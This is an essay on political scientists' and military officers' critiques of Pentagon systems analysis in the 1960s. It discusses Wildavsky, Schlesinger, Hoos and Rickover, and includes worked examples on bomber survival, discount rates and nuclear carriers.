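# Critiques of systems analysis as expert judgment disguised as quantification

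## What systems analysis was and what its critics charged

Systems analysis is a method of comparing ways to reach a goal by their estimated costs and effects, while leaving the goal itself open to question. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, developed it after the Second World War to advise on which weapons to build and how to use them. Robert McNamara brought it into the Pentagon when he became Secretary of Defense in January 1961, and through the 1960s a civilian staff used it to review what the armed services wanted to buy. Political scientists, military officers and former analysts charged that much of what this staff presented as calculation was expert judgment. Alain Enthoven, who led the staff, answered that stating assumptions lets outsiders challenge them, which they cannot do with unstated judgments. The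 dispute matters today because researchers have begun to model the risks of artificial intelligence with numbers that come largely from experts' estimates.

### From bomber formations to defence budgets

Systems analysis grew out of operations research, an older and narrower practice that used mathematics and observed data to improve a given operation with a fixed objective. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955), Charles Hitch described a typical wartime problem, which was to choose the formation bombers should fly on raids deep into Germany. The analysts knew the aircraft, the bombs and the targets, and they had a clear objective of losing as few bombers as possible for a given amount of destruction.

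After the war, RAND, where Hitch headed the economics department, took on questions about military forces that would not exist for years. Almost everything the wartime analyst could take as known was now a variable. Hitch counted about ten variables even in a drastically simplified comparison of future bombers, including speed, range, bases and enemy defences. If each took only two values, there were over 1,000 cases, and with four values there were over a million. Analysts therefore had to decide which variables mattered and drop the rest, and Hitch admitted that they did so "for the most part by sheer judgment". He thought this was where most unsuccessful studies went wrong.

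RAND designed systems analysis for the problems in which there was least to measure. In *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, RAND's textbook for users of such studies, Quade and Boucher (1968) used a household example to distinguish it from cost-effectiveness analysis, which ranks options by how much of a chosen measure of effect each gives for its cost. A man who has decided to buy a washing machine can use cost-effectiveness analysis, comparing the machines' costs with their capacity to find the best buy. A couple who have decided only to raise their standard of living need systems analysis, because they must choose among a car, a piano and a trip to Europe, and their main difficulty is working out what they want. *What Would You Say You Do Here?* (2026), a primer from CNA, a research centre that advises the US Navy, still makes much the same distinction between operations research,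 which suits problems with clear, quantifiable objectives, and systems analysis, which suits problems whose objectives are vague and whose useful measures are hard to find.

McNamara had a practical reason to want systems analysis. Enthoven recalled in his *Oral History Transcript* (1968) that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, used to recommend forces without telling the Secretary what they would cost, while budget officials recommended sums without saying what forces the money would buy. Hitch, McNamara's comptroller, linked forces to budgets through the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS). It combined a multi-year budget organized by military purpose, an information system to track money and progress, and systems analyses of the alternatives. In 1965 President Johnson ordered the civilian agencies to adopt PPBS as well.

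Enthoven, another RAND economist, ran the analysis staff, which had 26 members when Time's *Defense* profiled him at age 32. In 1965 McNamara gave the staff its own assistant secretary. This Systems Analysis Office reviewed the services' proposals for weapons and forces. The civilians' main product was the Draft Presidential Memorandum, a detailed comparison of alternative forces. These memoranda rose in number from 3 in 1961 to 16 by 1968, according to the Historical Office of the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

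In September 1961, for example, Hitch's analysts applied optimistic, median and pessimistic factors to the survival, reliability and penetration of nuclear weapons. They concluded that the extra $10 billion the services wanted would add very little destruction. They also calculated that 45 more B-52 bombers would cost as much as 250 protected Minuteman missiles or six Polaris submarines. McNamara later stopped at 1,000 Minutemen, and he thought the Air Force's case for many more had no objective analytical basis. The services could still advise, but they now had to argue in the analysts' terms. By the end of 1968 McNamara had left and the centralised system was in decline, though the PPBS framework survived.

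### The steps of a study

A study begins with an objective, and RAND's analysts prided themselves on not accepting the client's version of it. For fiscal year 1952 Congress authorised about $3.5 billion for air bases, roughly half of it to be spent overseas, and RAND was to study how to acquire and maintain the foreign bases most cheaply. Albert Wohlstetter, the analyst in charge, spent months on this question before deciding that it was the wrong one and that the study should ask where to base the whole bomber force. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) therefore considered construction costs together with the distance from bases to targets and the number of bombers an enemy would probably destroy on the ground. The Air Force decided to keep its bombers in the United States and to use overseas bases only for refuelling and staging. An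 Air Force committee later estimated that the study had saved over $1 billion in construction alone.

The alternatives come next, and they need not resemble one another. Shelters, interceptor aircraft and the threat of retaliation are all ways of protecting civilians from air attack. To compare them, the analyst needs a measure of effectiveness, a scale showing how far each achieves the objective. Often this measure can only be a stand-in. Deterrence exists in an enemy's mind, so analysts counted the deaths or industrial damage a force could inflict. Quade and Boucher warned that a force able to kill 50 per cent more people does not provide 50 per cent more deterrence, and might provide less if it looks too threatening.

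A model then gives the expected effects and costs of each alternative. It may be a set of equations, a computer program, a war game or a purely verbal account. Cost means whatever the buyer must give up to get an alternative, usually expressed as money spent on purchase and operation over several years. For a weapon that does not yet exist, the analyst has to estimate the cost too.

The last element is the criterion, the rule for choosing. Analysts commonly either fix the budget and choose the most effective alternative, or fix the effect and choose the cheapest. Choosing the highest ratio of effect to cost ignores scale and can favour a force that is cheap but far too small. L. Mendel Rivers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, mocked cost-effectiveness along these lines by remarking that a rifle costs more than a bow and arrows.

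When several effects matter, the criterion has to weigh them against each other. Quade and Boucher made up three weapon systems to illustrate this. They scored each one by multiplying the number of targets destroyed by the logarithm of what it would cost the enemy to halve its losses, then dividing by the product of American lives lost and hours taken. Then they replaced the logarithm with a square root.

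| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy targets destroyed | 80 | 100 | 150 |
| Hours to destroy 50 targets | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| US lives lost (millions) | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Cost to the enemy of halving its losses ($ billion) | 3 | 12 | 180 |
| Score with the logarithm | 4.4 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Score with the square root | 6.9 | 6.9 | 10.1 |

Y ranks first if the formula uses the logarithm, and Z ranks first if it uses the square root, although the facts about the weapons are the same. A decision-maker could also reject both formulas and choose X, reasoning that threatening 80 targets is enough and that Z would leave the enemy no choice but to attack. Quade and Boucher called such formulas extremely arbitrary and advised against using them unless logic or evidence determined their form.

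Analysts spent most of their time manipulating the model. Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, told an Air Force audience that this was less critical than asking a fruitful question, devising good alternatives and interpreting the results.

### Two bomber forces

An invented example, much simpler than any real study, shows the kinds of step separately. An air force can buy either of two bomber forces with the same money. Force A has 100 aircraft at ordinary bases. Force B has 60, because part of the money paid for shelters and warning systems. Each aircraft that gets into the air destroys 2 targets, and the analyst prefers the force that destroys more.

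| Assumption | Targets destroyed by A | Targets destroyed by B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No losses on the ground | 100 × 2 = 200 | 60 × 2 = 120 | A |
| Surprise attack; 40% of A and 80% of B survive | 40 × 2 = 80 | 48 × 2 = 96 | B |
| Surprise attack; 50% of A and 80% of B survive | 50 × 2 = 100 | 48 × 2 = 96 | A |

The multiplication is indisputable, but the survival shares are guesses, because nobody had ever observed a nuclear attack on a bomber base. The figure of 2 targets per aircraft is also a guess, but changing it would not affect the ranking as long as it stayed the same for both forces. The whole comparison depends on an estimate that the two forces cost the same.

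The analyst made value choices before any of this, by deciding to count destroyed targets and to treat more destruction as better. Those choices leave out the lives lost at home and the chance that a large, exposed force tempts an enemy to strike first. Whether to allow for a surprise attack depends on what the force is for, and no measurement can settle what it should be for. A government that plans to strike first can use the top row, but one that hopes to deter an attack by being able to survive it needs the rows with losses.

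Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption to see how far the result moves, as in the last two rows. If 80% of B survives, the forces tie when 48% of A survives. Reporting that threshold shows the decision-maker which guess to worry about, whereas reporting only that B wins by 96 to 80 hides the guess. The threshold also suggests another option, protecting A better. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) took this course with the real bombers, recommending 50 linked measures to lengthen the warning of an attack and help more aircraft escape it. The Air Force could spend money to improve survival, and the comparison would then have to include that cost.

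### The charge in four parts

Both the analysts and their critics accepted that judgment went into the studies. Hitch wrote that intuition and judgment ran all through them, and CNA still calls subjective judgment an inextricable part of such work. Showing that a study contains opinions is therefore not a criticism of it. The critics objected that the numbers disguised the opinions. Their complaint consists of four claims, any of which can be true when the others are false.

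1. Analysts hide a value choice in the measure. A reader who sees 96 against 80 does not see the decision to count targets. Enthoven agreed that value judgments were an integral part of the analysis, and in 1964 he wrote that the analyst's job was to bring to light where they entered. What divides the two sides is whether the finished studies did so.

2. Analysts enter guesses as data. In a teaching example in Quade and Boucher's book, M. G. Weiner "arbitrarily" assumed that one aircraft causes 25 enemy casualties per attack. With 75 aircraft in a wing, each flying once a day, that makes 1,875 casualties a day, which already looks like something somebody counted. Some steps later one mix of air and ground forces turns out to be $7.6 billion cheaper than another that is equally effective. Weiner labelled his guess, and he warned readers not to take the example too seriously. The critics had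 in mind studies in which the label was missing by the time the result reached the Secretary. Guesses also compound. Hitch calculated that if a study rests on ten best guesses, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is below 1 per cent.

3. Analysts present their choice of model as given by the problem. The two-force example treats nuclear war as one surprise attack followed by one reply. Another analyst might have modelled a crisis that lasts for weeks, with time to disperse the bombers, and A's exposed bases would then matter much less. Quade and Boucher accepted that no single model suits every question about the same activity. Ralph Strauch, a former RAND analyst, went further and called some problems "squishy", meaning that no mathematical formulation captures them unambiguously.

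4. The numerical form earns belief that the evidence does not. This claim concerns readers more than calculations, and it could hold even for a study that states every assumption. McNamara's analysts certainly set great store by the form. In their eyes, the OSD Historical Office writes, systems analysis epitomised rationality and objectivity, and Time quoted Enthoven telling the Naval War College that defence planning must become "an intellectual rather than an emotional process". The services drew their own conclusion. They adopted his methods, often choosing categories into which they could fit whatever data supported the forces they already wanted, and one Air Force general joked that his service's programme was cost-effective "no matter what the cost". That is good evidence that people in the Pentagon thought numbers persuasive. It does not establish that the numbers did persuade, which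 would take a comparison between the belief a figure won and the belief the same opinion would have won in words.

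## Political scientists: efficiency figures contain political choices

Political scientists made much of the case that analysts hide value choices in their measures. Aaron Wildavsky of the University of California, Berkeley, presented it in *The Political Economy of Efficiency* (1966), about a year after PPBS reached the civilian agencies. He argued that efficiency is a technical matter only when someone else has set the objective, and that the new methods let analysts help choose it.

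### From a technical question to a political one

In *PPBS* (1967), a version of the essay for general readers, Wildavsky started from what he called pure efficiency: reaching a given objective at the lowest cost, or getting as much of it as possible for a given sum. Suppose a city tells an engineer to get 10,000 people a day across a river. Whether a bridge or a ferry would be cheaper is a question of pure efficiency, and anyone who accepts the target can check the answer.

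Wildavsky called efficiency "mixed" when the objective itself depends on what it costs. If carrying 10,000 people across a river is very expensive and carrying 7,000 is cheap, the analyst may recommend 7,000. That may be good advice, but it includes a judgment that the other 3,000 crossings are not worth the money, and that judgment cannot be calculated. An analyst who pursues "total" efficiency also proposes to change who decides, for instance by taking control of river crossings away from two rival counties. Wildavsky placed systems analysis at the mixed stage because its practitioners openly revised objectives as they worked, and PPBS at the total stage because a budget organised by purpose gives power to the officials who define the purposes.

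Wildavsky argued that even cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's gains and losses in money, depends on a political theory. The theory holds that the economy should serve the preferences individuals reveal in the market, and that the government should not impose its own. But market prices reflect the existing distribution of income, so people with more money have more say. Suppose a city can build one of two roads. The first would save an hour a week for each of 1,000 people, who would each pay $10 a week for it. The second would do the same for 2,000 people who earn less and would each pay $4. The benefits are $10,000 and $8,000 a week, so the first road ranks higher if the two cost the same, although the second saves twice as many hours. Using these prices favors the better-off, even though nobody entered that preference into the analysis. This part of Wildavsky's argument rests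 on logic rather than case studies, and it applies to any study that uses market values without adjusting them for income.

Wildavsky added that nobody knows how to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, so no single scale can rank a dam against rent subsidies. In *The Impact of Management Science on Political Decision Making* (1971), Michael White, an organisation researcher at Northwestern University, answered that governments make such comparisons whatever method they use. A government that gives its next dollar to a supersonic airliner instead of an anti-poverty programme has already compared the two groups who would benefit. White is right that the comparison is unavoidable. This does not make the analyst's scale correct, but it does mean that governments still make a value choice when they refuse to calculate.

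Wildavsky complained that analysts could also "fudge" a cost-benefit study by adding benefits such as recreation or by changing the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future gains. The rate matters greatly for long-lived projects. A benefit of $1 million fifty years away counts as about $228,000 today at 3 per cent and about $54,000 at 6 per cent. Choosing between these rates is partly a judgment about how much the present generation owes to later ones, but it appears in the finished table as a technical setting.

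Wildavsky thought systems analysts had good ways of getting around uncertainty, although none of removing it. Besides sensitivity analysis, they could ask whether a ranking would hold after a large change in the world, such as a new alliance between major powers. They could also resolve every doubt in favor of the leading option's rivals, to see whether it still ranked first. But someone must still choose which assumptions to vary and how far. Wildavsky described analysts as trying out a solution before they understand the problem well, then altering objectives, assumptions and models until they have something better than the known alternatives. He listed "creativity, daring, and nerve" among the basic features of the work. A reader who sees only the final comparison of costs has no reason to suspect how much it depends on these personal qualities.

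### Values that are hard to count

James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who became Secretary of Defense in 1973, observed in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967) that analysts can usually express costs in money, but a programme may have many objectives that can't be measured on one scale. Converting those objectives into money takes "rather arbitrary and subjective judgments by the analyst". If the analyst gives up on converting them, the study becomes a crude comparison of costs alone and favours the cheapest option.

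Schlesinger also worried that analysis could "disguise fundamental choice problems as efficiency problems", and gave wilderness as an example. Planners usually balanced several uses of public land at the margin, adding a little more logging or a few more roads wherever the gain exceeded the loss. That works for most forests. But a wilderness is by definition land that nobody has improved for other purposes, so a planner who starts by looking for the best mix of uses has already decided against keeping a wilderness. That decision does not appear as a number in the study, so a reader who checked every figure would still miss it.

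Government agencies made similar choices when they defined their output. Schlesinger noted that they tended to count whatever they had always produced. The Forest Service was supposed to provide recreation as well as timber, but professional foresters dominated it, so he was not surprised that people thought it had spent too much on growing trees and too little on visitors. He suggested that small sums spent on sawmill research might have brought a better return than much larger sums spent on growing more trees. Even a careful study of timber output would have missed both possibilities.

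Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, made the complaint more general in *Policy Science: Analysis or Ideology?* (1972). An analyst can in principle include any value, but Tribe argued that in practice the techniques favour values that are easy to measure and express in common units, and so are not the neutral tools their users take them to be. *Soft Values, Policy Analysis and the Legal Process* (Arup, 1982) calls values "soft" if they are difficult or impossible to express in money or other numbers. In a study of a new motorway, for example, the minutes drivers save have a standard price, but residents' attachment to a neighbourhood the road would destroy has none. An analyst could invent a price from a survey, but this would not fully answer Tribe, who also objected that the techniques treat the way people reach a decision as only a means to a result. Residents may care whether anyone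 consulted them, whatever the city builds.

White thought that critics exaggerated how much of government work was unmeasurable. Housing, transport, banking and agriculture all have markets in which people show what they want. For fields where results are harder to measure, he cited the evaluation of Head Start, a federal programme for poor preschool children. Two officials connected with the study argued that, although the programme had many other objectives, the government should judge it mainly by whether it improved the children's chances in life. The evaluators measured lasting changes in thinking and motivation. People who attacked these measures had not objected when a few earlier studies used them and found lasting gains. That is a fair point against those critics, but the example also supports Tribe, because someone first had to decide that the measurable goal was the main one.

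### Bargaining as an alternative

Wildavsky thought that governments could decide rationally without analysts. He drew on Charles Lindblom, a Yale economist who had argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials do better to compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and to treat each choice as one in a series. Officials working this way can agree on a policy without agreeing on values. In one of Lindblom's examples, liberals supported extending old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare system, and conservatives supported it to weaken union demands for private pensions. If both sides had needed to rank their objectives first, as a formal analysis requires, they might never have reached the policy they both wanted.

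Wildavsky took from the philosopher Paul Diesing the idea that politics has its own rationality. This rationality concerns the institutions through which people settle disputes, and every other decision depends on those institutions. A plan that saves money but damages a society's ability to reach agreement can therefore be irrational overall. Wildavsky pointed out that a president who forces through an efficient plan uses up favours, makes enemies and may lose votes, and that cost-benefit studies leave out all of these effects. He feared that economic reasoning would displace political reasoning because only economic reasoning had trained advocates.

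The weakness of this defence is that bargaining also gives some people more weight than others. It weights them by how well they have organised, while cost-benefit analysis weights them by income. White noted that some interests face technical barriers to organising at all, and that politicians and bureaucrats have effective ways to ignore others. An analyst might be the only person to mention such interests. White also thought the idea that people agree more easily if they leave their goals unstated was better suited to selling vegetables than to spending taxes. He blamed step-by-step policymaking for American farm subsidies, urban renewal and the Vietnam War. Analysts had worked on the war as well, but these examples do show that a process can be inclusive in theory and still produce bad results.

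Schlesinger was harsher still about politics, which he called "the art of calculated cheating" when it came to winning support. Politicians liked to announce a programme during its cheap early stages, before anyone had worked out the full cost. The Johnson administration had promised to eliminate poverty before it had developed the means to do so. Systems analysts wanted to see the whole cost before starting, and Schlesinger thought it ironic that Johnson had ordered every agency to use their methods. If Schlesinger's description is accurate, political bargaining hides costs at least as much as cost-benefit tables hide values.

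In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), Wildavsky narrowed his criticism to the budgeting system, which he argued was damaging the analysis it was supposed to promote. He wrote that nobody knew how to do what PPBS required and that agency staff spent their time fitting activities into programme categories and filling in the accompanying memoranda. Good analysis took a lot of time, talent and money, so he argued that an agency should reserve it for a few important questions. He wanted small units that reported directly to the head of the agency and spent half their time on long-range work. He thought they would do best where goals were easy to specify, a large margin of error was tolerable and the policy cost enough to justify the study.

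White replied that the Defense Department and several large corporations had been running such systems before 1965, and that Wildavsky had offered no criteria for saying that they had failed. He also observed that Wildavsky's proposals could be found in hundreds of articles on how to start an operations research group, so the best-known critic of efficiency figures had recommended much the same arrangements as the profession he criticised. Wildavsky's 1966 essay is evidence that the figures contain political choices, but he did not conclude that governments should stop producing them.

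### Aerospace engineers in California

Wildavsky wrote mostly about methods, while Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley's Space Sciences Laboratory, watched California's government buy them. The state had hired aerospace companies to apply systems analysis to crime, waste management, transport and information storage, and it later added welfare. Edmund Brown, then governor, had suggested that the know-how for putting a man on the moon would also help fathers get to work on time. *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (1967) describes how the companies won the work with proposals that listed at length what they had done for the Air Force and for the Mercury and Gemini space missions.

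The people who carried out the studies were often less impressive than the proposals. Hoos reported that in a team of five, one might be the project leader while the others received titles such as "demography specialist" in fields they had studied at most as an undergraduate minor. Some ignored the specialists their own companies had hired as consultants. Many of their recommendations were common sense or ordinary preconceptions, which the analysis neither produced nor supported. If Hoos was right, this was worse than a biased calculation, because the calculation had no bearing on the advice and only made it look scientific.

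The crime study shows how a value could be left out of an analysis. The state gave a contractor six months to work out how to cope with crime. One engineer involved observed that electronic surveillance was already a reality, and that people would have to put a price on their values and fight to have them included in the system, or they would be left out. Hoos concluded that if detecting crime is the main objective, surveillance will look good however far it goes, because nothing in the model counts against it. In the waste study, sanitary engineers could handle parts of the problem with confidence. But the best way to dispose of waste depended on environmental standards, what people found ugly and which local authority had jurisdiction, and sanitary engineering could not settle any of these.

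Hoos also said that GIGO, programmers' joking acronym for "garbage in, garbage out", had come to mean "garbage in, gospel out". She explained why bad studies met so little criticism. A poor study made the officials who had commissioned it look foolish, so they praised it in public. Other analysts kept quiet because their own work might be criticized next. Administrators who did not understand the mathematics were reluctant to ask about it.

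Her evidence is limited because she was an observer reporting on studies that she did not name or reproduce, and she gave no example of a calculation that a different value would have changed. She called definite conclusions premature. She also found that the studies varied widely in quality and that people who knew the subject produced the better ones. This suggests that the problem lay in staffing as much as in the method, and her remedy was to include social scientists and other specialists in every team. Hoos addressed computer specialists on the subject in *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems* (1968), and Hoos (1972) extended the criticism in a book that covered health, education, welfare and crime. A. Alan Post, who advised California's legislature on its budget, endorsed the book and called systems analysis one of America's big businesses. His praise suggests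 that at least one experienced reader of such studies recognised what she described.

### Hidden values and visible ones

All of this shows that the studies contained values, which Enthoven had never denied. Whether analysts hid those values is a separate question that depends partly on who was reading. An economist would know that market prices reflect incomes and would immediately look for the discount rate, but a legislator with a table of totals might do neither. White rightly pointed out that Wildavsky had learned from other analysts' criticism about the adjustments he called fudging, so professionals could and did find these choices.

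Finding these assumptions was not always enough. Schlesinger described the case for a dam at Marble Canyon, on the Colorado River. The Bureau of Reclamation had calculated the costs by assuming a load factor of 80 per cent, meaning that the plant would produce 80 per cent of its maximum output. After some criticism, it said that the dam would serve a different purpose and lowered the estimate to 50 per cent. If the dam cost the same either way, each unit of electricity would then cost 60 per cent more, but nobody made the bureau redo its sums. The standard defence of systems analysis is that people can debate an assumption once an analyst has stated it. Someone did challenge this one, but the challenge made no difference because Congress was willing to be persuaded.

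A second case from Schlesinger supports the analysts. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep three uranium enrichment plants running, although the military no longer needed them, and to stockpile fuel for reactors some 15 years ahead. Schlesinger applied a discount rate of 5 per cent. At that rate a dollar grows to about $2.08 over 15 years, so producing early made sense only if enrichment would later cost more than twice as much. Yet the commission was predicting that electricity, one of the main costs of enrichment, would become cheaper. A short calculation had exposed an assumption that nobody had stated. Schlesinger, who gave systems analysis "two and a half cheers", thought that forcing out hidden interests in this way was one of its main uses.

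The clearest evidence of deliberate concealment comes from White, a defender of systems analysis. He argued that analysts had to state their goals explicitly, but that the goals need not be known outside the agency, and that analysts could and often did conceal them for tactical reasons. He meant this to reassure people who feared that open goals would cause conflict. But a goal known only within the agency is hidden from Congress and the public, even if the analyst has written it down explicitly.

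### Too much influence or none

White noticed that the critics feared different things. He called their criticism "optimistic" if it assumed that analysts would gain real power over public policy, and "pessimistic" if it assumed that nobody would act on the analysts' advice. Wildavsky made both kinds of criticism, since he held that PPBS was impossible and also that it would reshape the political system. White expected analysis to have little influence on society in the near future.

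Schlesinger had already given a reason why both fears might be justified in different places. At the Pentagon, the Secretary had held legal authority to overrule the services since 1958, the services had little public support to call on, and McNamara could draw on years of earlier research. Civilian agencies had loyal clients among the voters and friends in Congress, and most had little research to build on. An analyst's figures were therefore more likely to settle a dispute over bombers than one over dams.

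A study could also be useful to officials without influencing what they decided. Hoos found that the Californian studies had political value regardless of their quality. An official who handed a difficult problem to outside experts could not be accused of delay. If the experts agreed with him, he could publish their report. If they disagreed, he could have his own staff review the report and classify the findings as a state secret.

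## Military officers: civilian guesses replaced experience of war

Military officers also distrusted the Pentagon's new figures, but they objected to the inputs rather than to the use of arithmetic. The services already used cost-effectiveness studies to work out what they needed. Under McNamara, as Air & Space Forces Magazine explained, they also had to send the civilians such studies with their requests, covering perhaps four or five alternatives. Many of the numbers that decided a result were opinions about combat, such as how many bombers would get through or whether a ship's fuel would arrive. Officers complained that civilians with no combat experience were supplying these opinions and overruling people who had it.

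General Thomas White, who had retired as Air Force chief of staff in 1961, described the new "defense intellectuals" in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1963 as a "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" type. He doubted that these young professors and mathematicians were worldly enough to stand up to the country's enemy. His successor, General Curtis LeMay, who had led bombing raids in the Second World War, complained in *America Is in Danger* (1968) that civilian pundits had invaded the military profession and that serving officers were not free to answer them in public.

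These complaints were mainly about people, but Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, turned them into an argument about calculations. *Nuclear-Powered Vessels in the United States Navy* (Kizer, 1972) collects much of his testimony to Congress. In 1965 Rickover pointed out that analysts could assume that the fleet would have bases near the fighting, a safe supply line at sea and no need for sustained high speed. "They can assume all these things but they cannot insure them," he said. Once analysts had made such an assumption, their calculations no longer accounted for the possibility that it was false.

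Rickover also made a less careful argument in 1966, when he told a House subcommittee that on a cost-effectiveness basis the American colonists would not have revolted and the Greeks would not have stood up to the Persians at Thermopylae. Acquisition Talk's *Great accomplishments do not the result from careful cost-effectiveness analysis* (2022) reprints the passage. His examples are weak because the Greeks lost at Thermopylae, and a list of famous gambles leaves out most of those that failed.

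The officers were making two claims that need separate evidence: that guesses decided the answers, and that officers would have guessed better.

### A submarine worth 1.41 submarines

Rickover took his best example from his own programme. In *Nuclear Warships and the Navy's Future* (1974), a speech to the San Diego Press Club, he said that the Navy's systems analysts had studied nuclear submarines in 1948, before anyone had built one. They calculated that a nuclear submarine would be worth 1.41 times as much as a conventional one but cost about twice as much. Each dollar spent on nuclear submarines would therefore buy only about 70 per cent as much effect as a dollar spent on conventional ones, so the analysts concluded that nuclear power was not worthwhile.

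The arithmetic is correct. For the price of 100 conventional submarines the Navy could have bought 50 nuclear ones, which at 1.41 each would equal about 70 conventional ones. But this treats submarines as interchangeable, so that enough of the cheaper kind can always make up for the better kind. That may be reasonable when both kinds do the same job, but not when only one of them can do it. Kizer records that by November 1970 the Navy's Polaris submarines, which are nuclear-powered and carry ballistic missiles, had completed 839 patrols and spent more than 50,000 days submerged, or about 60 days a patrol. A diesel submarine has to come up for air to recharge its batteries, so no number of them could have hidden in this way. Rickover made the same point about surface ships when he said that spending equal sums on two kinds of escort buys "two different capabilities".

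The ratio also leaves out what the Navy would learn from building the first nuclear submarine. Nobody in 1948 could have included Polaris in the calculation, because the missile did not exist. The figure of 1.41 measures the submarine's usefulness in the roles the analysts had in mind and excludes any that someone might invent once the ship was available.

Rickover told this story 26 years later, after his programme had won, and he did not explain how the analysts reached 1.41. Readers therefore cannot tell from his account which of their assumptions was wrong, or whether the analysts mentioned the figure's limits. The foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* supports his wider point that the Navy at first opposed the programme.

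Even if Rickover's account is accurate, it supports only half of the officers' case. It is a good example of a guess presented as a precise number. But the analysts worked for the Navy, 13 years before McNamara arrived, and the Navy used their result to argue that it would get only half as many submarines each year. Rickover credited Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission with saving the project. McNamara's civilians liked nuclear submarines enough to speed up Polaris production.

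### Nuclear power for aircraft carriers

The dispute over aircraft carriers is better documented because much of it took place in front of Congress. Kizer, who described it at length, was a naval officer who had served on a nuclear frigate and wanted the Navy to have more nuclear ships. The Navy at first recommended nuclear power for the future *John F. Kennedy*, the carrier in its budget for fiscal year 1963. McNamara persuaded the Navy's leaders to change their recommendation, and Congress funded an oil-fired ship. In 1963 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pressed McNamara to reconsider.

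Senator Hickenlooper asked McNamara if he meant that a farm truck that gets the grain to town in time at 30 miles an hour is just as efficient as one that can do 80. McNamara thought it was an excellent analogy. He said the farmer would pay twice as much for the faster truck if he would otherwise lose his harvest, but his grain was already getting to town. When another member asked which carrier he would choose if money were no object, McNamara eventually said he would prefer the nuclear one at equal cost.

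The truck comparison works only if the farmer knows how much grain he will have and how far away the town will be. McNamara considered the Soviet Union the main defence problem and did not think a nuclear carrier would strengthen the United States against it. He expected such a ship to be much more useful only in "quite exceptional" circumstances. Rickover and his supporters expected carriers to fight far from home while the enemy attacked their supply lines. Neither side based its expectation on measurement. An admiral might know better than an economist what happens to a carrier when its tankers fail to arrive, but the likelihood of a long, limited war depended on foreign policy, which combat experience did little to help predict.

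McNamara asked the Navy for a comprehensive quantitative study of whether its future fleet would make full use of nuclear power. Rickover told Senator Henry Jackson's subcommittee on national security that this had delayed the choice of one ship's power plant by a year, and that each answer had led to more questions. The Defense Department then chose oil, partly to avoid further delay. Rickover asked whether it was necessary to study the whole future of the Navy before making that choice.

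American carriers took part in sustained raids in the Vietnam War from February 1965, and the Navy reported that the nuclear-powered *Enterprise* was launching 20 per cent more attack sorties (individual aircraft missions) than the conventional carriers. Kizer quotes a March 1966 article in *Science* by Luther Carter, who wrote that McNamara and his staff now found the Navy's studies convincing on the whole. A nuclear ship's main advantage was that it could launch more sorties before it had to leave for fuel and ammunition. Congress authorised the nuclear-powered *Nimitz* for fiscal year 1967, and McNamara's last plan, presented in 1968, called for four nuclear carriers.

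Carter concluded that the Navy's judgment, which relied heavily on experienced officers' intuition, seemed to have been better than McNamara's early judgments. This is the strongest evidence for the officers in the dispute. Still, the Navy's conventional carriers included several old Essex-class ships, so the reactor may not explain all of the 20 per cent. And the officers won by producing their own cost-effectiveness studies.

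It is also unclear whether 20 per cent more sorties made the nuclear carrier a better buy. The *Kennedy* had cost $277 million, and McNamara reported in 1968 that the *Nimitz* would cost 96 per cent more, or about $543 million. Rickover objected to comparing purchase prices because a nuclear ship's price included fuel for at least ten years, while a conventional ship's included no oil. He preferred to compare the lifetime costs of whole task groups, each with a carrier and four escorts. He said in 1974 that a nuclear carrier added 2 per cent to that cost and each nuclear escort another 1 per cent. The table applies both figures to a carrier that does 20 per cent more than a conventional one.

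| What the comparison counts as cost | Extra cost of a nuclear carrier | Effect per dollar (conventional = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of the carrier | 96% | 1.20 ÷ 1.96 = 0.61 |
| Lifetime cost of the carrier and four conventional escorts | 2% | 1.20 ÷ 1.02 = 1.18 |

People who agreed on everything that happened off Vietnam could still reach opposite conclusions. Neither cost figure is ideal. The 96 per cent figure includes inflation and every other difference between two ships built years apart. Rickover's 2 per cent includes the running costs that the purchase price omits, but almost any improvement to a carrier looks cheap as a share of the cost of the whole task group.

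Rickover also guessed at effectiveness. He said that an all-nuclear task group would cost 6 per cent more over its lifetime and be "at least 50 percent more effective". He gave sensible reasons, including much longer range and room for almost twice as much aircraft fuel, but no calculation that led from them to 50 per cent. Although any gain well above 6 per cent would have supported his conclusion, the 50 per cent figure was still an opinion expressed as a number.

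He had a better case about what the civilians' studies left out. In 1968 his colleague David Leighton read to a House subcommittee from a major study of escort ships, which listed the advantages of nuclear power that the analysts had not quantified. They included greater freedom to take evasive action, go around storms and keep operating when the supply system had broken down. The analysts had also assumed that supply ships would meet the carriers where they were fighting and that the enemy would sink none of them. These assumptions left out much of the danger that nuclear power was supposed to reduce.

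Leighton was reading from the analysts' own list, so they had not concealed these omissions. But the listed advantages added nothing to the score, and anyone who looked only at the totals would have treated each one as worthless. Harold Brown, the physicist who directed McNamara's defence research, also thought studies might be unfair to nuclear ships, because they assumed tactics developed over years of experience with conventional ones. This complicates the officers' argument, since their own experience was largely with conventional ships.

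Some of the calculations favoured nuclear power over oil. The Center for Naval Analyses estimated that a nuclear frigate would cost 1.2 times as much as a conventional one over its lifetime. Enthoven's office confirmed the figure and found that four nuclear escorts would be superior to five conventional ones at about the same total cost. The Pentagon nevertheless planned nuclear escorts for only two of its four nuclear carriers, while the Navy, the Joint Chiefs and the responsible committees of Congress wanted them for all four. By this stage the disagreement was largely about how much to spend. Rivers, the House Armed Services chairman, had refused in 1965 to trade quality against numbers. He wanted each class of warship to have the best features that technology allowed, within a balanced design, and as many ships as the country needed. This was a position about budgets, and the officers'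 experience of combat could not show that the country could afford it.

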